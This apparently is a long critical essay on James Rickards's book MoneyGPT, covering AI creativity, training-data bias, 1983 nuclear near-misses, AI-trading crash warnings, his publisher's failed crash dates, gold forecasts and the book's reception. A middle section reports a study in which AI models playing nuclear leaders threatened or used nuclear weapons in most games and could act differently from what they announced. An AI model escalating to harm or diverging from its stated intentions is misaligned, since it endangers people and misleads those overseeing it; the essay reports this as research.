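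Someone defending Rickards could answer that the proof was already implicit in the axioms of mathematics, but by that standard no human mathematician has ever found anything new either. A better answer is that Claude had help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so a person deserves part of the credit. But Rickards holds that anything apparently new in AI output comes from existing sources or from the user's question, and this proof could not have come from either because nobody had it yet.

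Rickards had become more cautious even before the proof. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, AI that would be to humans as humans are to apes, "will never arrive". By October 2026 he was writing that it "may never be achieved" and that computers' ability to create new knowledge "remains disputed". The later position is easier to defend, because one theorem doesn't show that superintelligence is coming. But the same article still says the trillion dollars AI companies are spending on the goal "will be wasted", which he can't know if the goal may be achievable.

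### Training data and propaganda

In the introduction to *MoneyGPT*, Rickards describes two unsigned essays about Russia's annexation of Crimea that the magazine *Foreign Policy* printed in 2023. GPT-4 wrote one and an undergraduate wrote the other, and the magazine invited readers to tell them apart. Rickards says he recognized GPT-4's essay after one sentence, which began with a "geopolitical chess game". He gave it a C+ and the student's a B, but thought both were badly wrong because they blamed the war on Russian aggression and left out the 2008 declaration that Ukraine would join NATO and what he calls the CIA-aided revolt of 2014. He blames the student's errors on the news media and GPT-4's errors on training data he says was full of Western propaganda.

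The exercise can't support that diagnosis. The 2008 declaration was front-page news, so its absence from the essay doesn't show that it was missing from the training data. Rickards writes that GPT-4 had access to the entire internet, and he complains elsewhere that AI companies trained their systems on his books. So his view of the war was probably in the data, and a different question might have led GPT-4 to include it. Short answers to general questions tend to follow the most common account, which is a weakness when that account is wrong. Whether it is wrong here depends on his claim that the war "has little to do with Russian expansion", which is hard to reconcile with Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, even if NATO's promise was a mistake.

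He has a stronger case on the filters that developers add to correct for bias. In an interview written up in Financial Sense's *How AI May Escalate Geopolitical Conflicts*, he points to an AI system that drew female popes and black Vikings. This was Google's Gemini in February 2024. Rickards says such systems were working as programmed. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. It stopped Gemini from drawing people while it worked on the problem. Google's deliberate choice therefore caused the images, although Google did not want that result.

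The Vikings also complicate his complaint about training data, because the data alone would almost certainly have produced white Vikings. Developers pass on the data's biases if they leave it alone, but correcting it adds some of their own. Rickards is right to ask whose values the correction serves. His answer, that Google and Meta spent a decade suppressing the truth about Covid, climate change and politics, is much weaker. On climate change in particular, overwhelming evidence supports the mainstream account that humans are causing the warming.

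AI can also invent things that were never in the data. Rickards calls this confabulation, after the condition in which a patient fills gaps in memory with made-up stories and believes them. The word suits a model that fills a gap in a report better than "hallucination" does. Yiu and colleagues also object to "hallucination", because it implies an ability to tell true from false. Rickards asks what use a system is if only an expert can spot its errors. A computer can spot the errors in a proof written in Lean, but there is no such check for an essay on Ukraine.

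He expects the problem to get worse as AI output fills the internet and becomes training data for later models, which he says are "getting dumber not smarter". Researchers have shown that models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. Developers can avoid much of this by keeping human writing in the training data and discarding answers that fail a check. The models of 2026 are plainly more capable than those of 2025.

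The introduction makes two slips about GPT, neither of which affects his argument. It ties the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-4, as does the publisher's page for the book, but ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 came out the following March. It also says GPT-4, with an estimated 1.7 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is a thousand times larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so GPT-4 would be about ten times larger. The figure of a thousand fits GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion.

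### Petrov and Perroots

Rickards bases his case for keeping AI away from nuclear weapons on two incidents in 1983. He argues that in both, a man used abductive logic to stop a war that a machine would have started.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported five incoming American missiles. In *Could AI Start Nuclear War?* (January 2024), Rickards writes that the word "LAUNCH" on the screen was a computer-generated order to retaliate, and that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov overrode it. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system made mistakes. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

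Rickards describes Petrov's reasoning accurately but mistakes the word on the screen for an order. It meant that the system had detected a launch. Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it, and he reported a false alarm. The country's leaders would still have had to decide on a counterattack, and they would also have wanted to know what the ground radars showed. Petrov was not the last barrier to war, but his call mattered because it kept a false warning from reaching frightened men with minutes to decide.

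The other incident came that November, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. The KGB had a worldwide program to look for signs of one and a computer model that compared Soviet strength with American strength. Rickards treats the model as an early AI. According to the Financial Sense account, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was overseeing the exercise, halted it before its final phase.

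This account differs from declassified American records. Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, and he did not run or stop the exercise, which finished as planned. After reports that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert, his commander asked whether to raise the alert level of American forces, and Perroots advised against it. A secret review for the White House in 1990, released in 2015, concluded that the officers involved had acted correctly, but on instinct rather than informed guidance. Perroots later wrote that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known everything he learned afterward. Historians disagree about how close the danger was. The 1990 review took the Soviet fear very seriously, while Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Moscow never came near to launching an attack.

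Petrov's decision is a good example of abduction, but that doesn't mean only a person could have made it. His main reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and a programmer could have written that as a rule. It would be harder to program a machine to doubt an alarm in a situation no one foresaw, but people don't reliably do that either. Petrov said later that other officers might well have passed the alarm up. Less than four weeks before his decision, Soviet officers had misjudged a Korean airliner and ordered a fighter to shoot it down, killing 269 people. Rickards mentions the airliner as a cause of the tension that autumn, but not as a failure of human judgment.

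### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The best-known recent test of AI in this role seems to confirm his fears. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

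Both sides made nuclear threats or raised their nuclear alert in 95 percent of the games. In the same share of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Neither side ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) highlights the effect of deadlines. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game it played against other models. With one, it won 75 percent of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Testing it only without a deadline would therefore have made it look safe.

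The rules explain some of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually brought a side closer to losing. To imitate accidents, the game also sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. These replacements caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No people played the game, so the study can't show that the models were more warlike than humans would have been. Payne does cite an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

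In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay objects that such abstract games reveal little about real escalation. In Keay's own simulations, which supplied a model with military doctrine and historical cases, nuclear use usually stayed limited and came when one side was about to lose a conventional war. This result is less alarming than Payne's, but still concerning.

Payne's games also don't fit well with Rickards's explanation of the danger. The models often judged their opponents well. Before one attack, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real one, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. The models had plenty of plausible explanations, but they lacked the horror of nuclear weapons that has helped to restrain human leaders since 1945. Rickards's point that computers have no empathy describes that lack better than his point about abductive logic does.

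### The kill chain

Rickards's rule is "Don't put AI in the nuclear kill chain". The kill chain is the steps from detecting a target to attacking it. Governments have already accepted a narrow version of this rule, in that no nuclear state proposes to let AI decide on a launch. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the study, Payne remarks that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT. In November 2024, the month *MoneyGPT* came out, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement isn't a binding treaty, and neither country can easily check what software the other uses.

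Rickards's rule also covers only the final decision. He would allow AI as "a resource or adjunct", with a role that is "data oriented, not decision oriented". But a kill chain starts with detection, and the rule as he states it would have allowed Oko, which only supplied data in 1983.

Officers may well trust a faulty machine, especially when they have little time. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. There was a human in the loop, as Rickards recommends, but the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon review of the Patriot's record in that war found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

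He also worries that a terrorist group or a small state could use deepfakes to provoke a war between great powers. Here too, relying on a human decision-maker is not a protection, because that person is the one being deceived. A more useful safeguard is a second source of warning that can't fail in the same way as the first, which is why the United States uses both satellites and ground radar to detect missile attacks. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, a single error could produce the same wrong result for each.

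## His crash forecasts, his investment advice and the book's reception

Rickards often pairs his warning that AI trading could amplify any crash with a warning that shares in AI companies are a bubble that will burst. Either could be right without the other, since the dot-com bubble burst in 2000 without AI traders, and AI traders could amplify a panic about a war. One of his reasons for expecting AI shares to fall is that cheaper AI would reduce its makers' earnings, but it would also let more funds afford to trade with AI, which would make the trading danger worse.

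### The bubble in AI shares

Rickards thinks that too much of the market depends on a few companies. In an interview at the time of the book's launch, he said that Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple were responsible for much of the S&P 500's rise, according to Taggart's notes (*James Rickards*, 2024). By October 2026, he was also questioning the profits, pointing to AI companies' large operating losses and to crashing prices for tokens, the units in which they sell computing power. Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI give away models that he considers comparable to the best American ones, and he expects many companies to choose them on price. He concedes that a free model still costs money to run and to connect to other systems.

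The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, is more concerned with debt. It describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a simple case of circular financing, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month, warns that such deals make real demand hard to gauge and that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations.

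The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If a borrower defaults, its lenders take the loss and may have to sell other assets. People who own no AI shares could therefore lose money too, as Rickards says.

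The Bank did not forecast a crash, however, and the financial system had just survived a bad month. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November. The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified recent falls by cutting their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. The same amplification sank LTCM, and it doesn't require AI.

Reuters' *Wall Street closes down sharply after Fed holds rates unchanged* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh is more optimistic about the spending and sees it as laying the groundwork for future growth. The same article has the best figure for doubting that there is a bubble. In July 2026, the S&P 500 traded at about 20 times its companies' expected earnings, compared with a ten-year average of 19 and about 25 near the dot-com peak.

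But expected earnings include profits from the boom. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the chipmaker counts the sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over perhaps five years, at $2 billion a year. Together they look more profitable while spending is growing than they will when it stops growing. If earnings came in a quarter below expectations, the same share prices would be 27 times earnings. According to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), Nvidia was down 8.1 percent on December 4, amid doubts about AI profits that had grown after a report that OpenAI was missing its own revenue targets. Rickards has good reason to suspect a bubble, but an investor can't tell from that when to sell.

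### April 11, 2025 and July 29, 2026

Rickards is careful about timing in his own articles and interviews, though Paradigm Press, which publishes his newsletter, has been much less careful in his name. Sharp reported in 2025 that Rickards thinks it is hard to predict when the bubble will end. In *The Real AI Threat*, Rickards (2026) advised readers not to bet against AI shares, because bubbles can grow and last far longer than people expect.

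In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2025) on January 23, 2025, Paradigm said Rickards had identified April 11 as a critical date, when an "AI Doom Loop" could set off a historic collapse. Paradigm said AI systems could deepen a crash by 20 percent within two hours, and that another 20 percent fall would follow. Two such falls would take 36 percent off the market, but they could not both happen in one day because US exchanges close for the day after a 20 percent fall. The release's example of unsupervised AI trading was JPMorgan's "Moneyball", which the bank had presented as a tool to help human fund managers avoid mistakes such as selling winners too early.

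US shares did plunge that April, but a week early and for a different reason. On April 2, President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent the next day and 6 percent the day after, and by April 8 it was almost 19 percent below its February record. On April 9, Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and the index rose 9.5 percent. On April 11, the day of the supposed doom loop, it rose 1.8 percent. It set a new record before the end of June.

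Paradigm deserves little credit for the near miss. The release didn't mention tariffs, the fall took days instead of hours, and it ended when the government changed its policy. The Federal Reserve's financial stability report that month described trading as strained but orderly and did not cite AI as a cause.

An incident on April 7 supports Rickards better. A false report that Trump was considering a 90-day pause spread from social media to financial television, and the S&P 500 swung from a loss of more than 4 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent. It fell back after the White House denied the story. This resembles his scenario of planted news, but the false story raised prices and was as short-lived as the hoaxes of 2013 and 2023.

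A paid advertisement in July 2026 gave a new date, July 29. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent that day, a drop that happens about once a month in an average year. Reuters linked the losses to the Federal Reserve's decision to leave interest rates unchanged, with three members dissenting, and to continued selling of AI chipmakers. The Fed publishes its meeting dates long in advance, so anyone could have known that a large move was likelier on July 29 than on most days. LPL Research's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026) shows the index ending that week about 1 percent higher. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) puts its December 2 close at 7,401, which was 1.2 percent above its July 29 close.

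On the predicted date, Rickards (2026) wrote in *Tech Bros Run the Marxist Playbook* about what Karl Marx can teach us about AI executives. Three days later, Paradigm released *You Don't Have to Own a Single AI Stock to Get Hurt* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), which didn't mention the failed date but advertised a presentation on how to survive the crash and perhaps profit from it.

### Hyperinflation and $10,000 gold

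Rickards's own forecasts are vaguer than Paradigm's, so they are harder to prove wrong. Critics say he warned of imminent hyperinflation in 2009, but his forecast on CNBC that October was milder. According to notes on the blog Prudent Investor Newsletters, he expected 4 percent inflation for 14 years, which he thought would halve the dollar's value. It would have cut it by 42 percent. Actual inflation averaged about 2.5 percent, which cut the dollar's value by 30 percent, so he was too gloomy, but much less wrong than a forecast of hyperinflation would have been.

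He went further in 2014. Zsolt Kovalszky, reviewing Rickards's *The Death of Money* for a journal of Hungary's central bank, summed up its message as the imminent collapse of the global monetary system. In a passage printed by TheBlaze (2014), Rickards listed financial warfare, deflation, hyperinflation and market collapse as threats to the dollar "likely to play out in the next few years". Economists usually define hyperinflation as prices rising by 50 percent a month, while US inflation peaked at 9.1 percent a year, in June 2022. Because he also listed deflation, either falling or soaring prices would have fit his forecast. He was right about financial warfare, but it came later than he predicted. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, eight years after his warning.

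In 2016, he said on The Investor's Podcast (*TIP113*) that the next crisis might come in 2018, because the last two had come in 1998 and 2008, but that this was "not a hard and fast prediction". A single ten-year gap is weak evidence of a pattern, and the caveat made his forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. US shares fell nearly 20 percent in late 2018 and recovered within months.

His forecast for gold is easier to check. In December 2025, he said it would not surprise him to see gold at $10,000 an ounce before the end of 2026. When the interviewer in The Singju Post asked about this in February, with gold at about $5,100, he replied that each further $1,000 is a smaller percentage gain than the one before. A rise from $9,000 to $10,000 is only 11 percent, which he called "kind of like a good month". The arithmetic is right, but gold would still have to nearly double from its February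 price to reach $10,000.

Gold fell instead. Christensen (2026), in *Gold's recovery faces a critical test*, reported a price of $3,782 on December 4, so gold would have to rise 164 percent in less than four weeks to reach $10,000. Rickards had also said in the February interview that gold had limited downside because central banks buy when the price dips, but by late November it had lost about a third of its value.

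### What he tells investors to own

Sharp reported Rickards's recommended portfolio in August 2025. The reasons in the table come partly from The Singju Post.

| Holding | Share of the portfolio | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, with a preference for miners | 20% | The market is overvalued |
| US Treasury notes and bonds | 10–20% | They gain value when interest rates fall |
| Cash, such as Treasury bills | Up to 30% | It holds its value and can buy bargains after a crash |
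| Gold | At least 10% | It does well in a crisis, and nobody can freeze it |
| Silver, residential property, venture capital and private equity | No figure | They spread the risk further |

He argues that an investor with 50 shares in ten industries is not diversified, because all of them will fall together in a crash. If shares lost half their value, a portfolio with 20 percent in shares would lose 10 percent from that fall, while one with 80 percent in shares would lose 40 percent. His advice to hold few shares is sound for someone who can't afford a large loss, but it is expensive for someone who can wait, because shares have usually grown faster than cash over long periods.

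Paradigm's August 2026 release exaggerates the same point. GlobeNewswire quotes him as saying that when the dot-com bubble burst, "the entire market crashed and didn't recover for 15 years". The Nasdaq took 15 years to recover, but the S&P 500 regained its peak in seven, and many cheap shares outside technology rose in 2000 as the Nasdaq fell. There was a similar but smaller split on December 4, 2026, when the S&P 500 was down 1.5 percent because of its largest AI companies, but Associated Press noted that more of its shares had risen than fallen.

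The portfolio has had mixed results so far. From the end of August 2025 to early December 2026, the S&P 500 rose about 15 percent and gold about 10 percent. Cash performed as he had predicted. In February, Rickards expected interest rates to "drop a lot" and give Treasury notes large gains. Instead, the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose from about 4.2 percent in August 2025 to 5 percent, and their fall in price cancelled out roughly all the interest they had paid.

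Gold has fallen sharply during market panics, when his readers would most need it. In *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s*, Christensen (2026) quotes the analyst Alex Kuptsikevich, who said November was gold's worst month since 2016 because investors were selling it to cover losses on shares. The same kind of selling in March 2020 pushed gold down about 12 percent in under two weeks, though it reached a record that summer. Gold may protect savings over the whole course of a crisis, but an investor who needs money during the panic can't count on it.

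Rickards's advice on cash also undermines his theory of the crash. He says that people with cash can buy when everything collapses, and cites Warren Buffett, whose company held more than a third of a trillion dollars in cash. Such buyers are the contrarians he says have disappeared from the market. His version of the crash therefore becomes less likely as more people follow his advice beforehand.

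### Money outside the banks

Rickards advises holding gold as physical metal in safe storage. He says a gold fund is fine for betting on the price, but its owner has only a share in a trust. He also expects governments to lock people out of their accounts in the next crisis, which he called "ice-nine" in *The Road to Ruin*, and says gold in a private vault "can't be frozen".

His fear has precedents. In March 2013, Cyprus closed its banks for almost two weeks, and its largest bank later converted nearly half of each customer's uninsured deposits into its own shares. In the best-known American precedent, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans in April 1933 to hand in most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and the following January the government raised the price to $35. Rickards cites a 75 percent rise in gold during the Great Depression as proof that it protects savings. The rise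 was 69 percent, and Americans who had obeyed the order got none of it. For most savers, insured deposits and Treasury bills are a simpler protection against a bank failure.

He also warns about central bank digital currencies (CBDCs), electronic money that a central bank issues directly to the public. Unlike cash, a CBDC could leave a record of every payment. AI could search those records for people who give to a certain cause or buy too much petrol, and the government could program the money to block some purchases or to expire.

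All of this is technically possible, but the United States is not close to issuing a CBDC. On January 23, 2025, the day of the "AI Doom Loop" press release, Trump signed an order forbidding federal agencies to establish, issue or promote one. A later president could revoke the order, so the House of Representatives passed a bill that July to put a ban into law. The Federal Reserve had already said it would not issue a CBDC without authorization from Congress.

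Banning central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) would not remove the danger he describes, because most payments already leave records at banks and card companies, and AI can search those too. Governments can also block spending without a CBDC. In February 2022, Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests by truck drivers. Protection from this depends mostly on the laws about who may see payment records and freeze accounts, whether or not a central bank issues the money.

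### His interest in alarm

Rickards earns money from people who are worried about a crash. He edits a newsletter and writes books for them, and Paradigm uses his warnings to attract subscribers. The February interview was for the media arm of Miles Franklin, a precious metals dealer.

Rickards's commercial interest in selling newsletters doesn't refute his arguments. The Bank of England has no such interest, and it shares his concern about AI and financial stability. His interest matters more for claims that readers can't easily check, above all his forecasting record. A January 2025 GlobeNewswire release credited him with predicting the 2008 crisis, Trump's victory in 2016 and the economic effects of Covid, and listed no failures. A publisher also has little to lose by naming dates for a crash, because it can quietly drop a wrong date and could advertise a correct one for years.

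In *The Real AI Threat*, Rickards suggests that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others may be warning about rogue AI to bring in regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. That is possible, but by the same reasoning readers could dismiss *MoneyGPT* as an advertisement for his newsletter.

### Reviews of the book

The *Financial Times* reviewed *MoneyGPT* in a roundup of new economics books. In the extract on the publisher's page, the reviewer finds the book convincing on the danger of AI that works as intended and says it makes "a powerful case for better guardrails". This is the book's most respectable endorsement, but the review is short and the publisher chose the extract.

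Other praise came from people who had interviewed Rickards. Marr, a *Forbes* columnist, called the fallacy of composition a compelling concept and drew most of his article from their conversation. He described the claim that AI could amplify crashes as controversial but didn't test it. Kiyosaki (2024), author of the personal finance book *Rich Dad Poor Dad*, called *MoneyGPT* a must-read and planned a study group of a hundred people. He introduced Rickards as "a longtime friend" and wrote that no one else was talking about AI's impact on markets and banks, although regulators had been doing so for years.

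The sales page for Rickards's audiobook opens with "Essential reading", credited to *Forbes* without a source article or the title of the book being praised. The phrase isn't in Marr's column, and the page's other *Forbes* quotation is in a list of praise for Rickards's works in general, so "Essential reading" may well describe an earlier book.

Readers quoted on the same page disagree. One calls it probably his most important book, while another notes that his recent books have become shorter and less thorough. The harshest gives it two stars and complains that it is short for its price, that it is light on content, and that part of it reads like an excerpt from a spy thriller Rickards had tried to write. The audiobook lasts about five hours, so the complaint about length is fair. Rickards told The Singju Post that a detailed forecast is almost by definition fiction because it hasn't happened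 yet, which is his answer to the complaint about the thriller.
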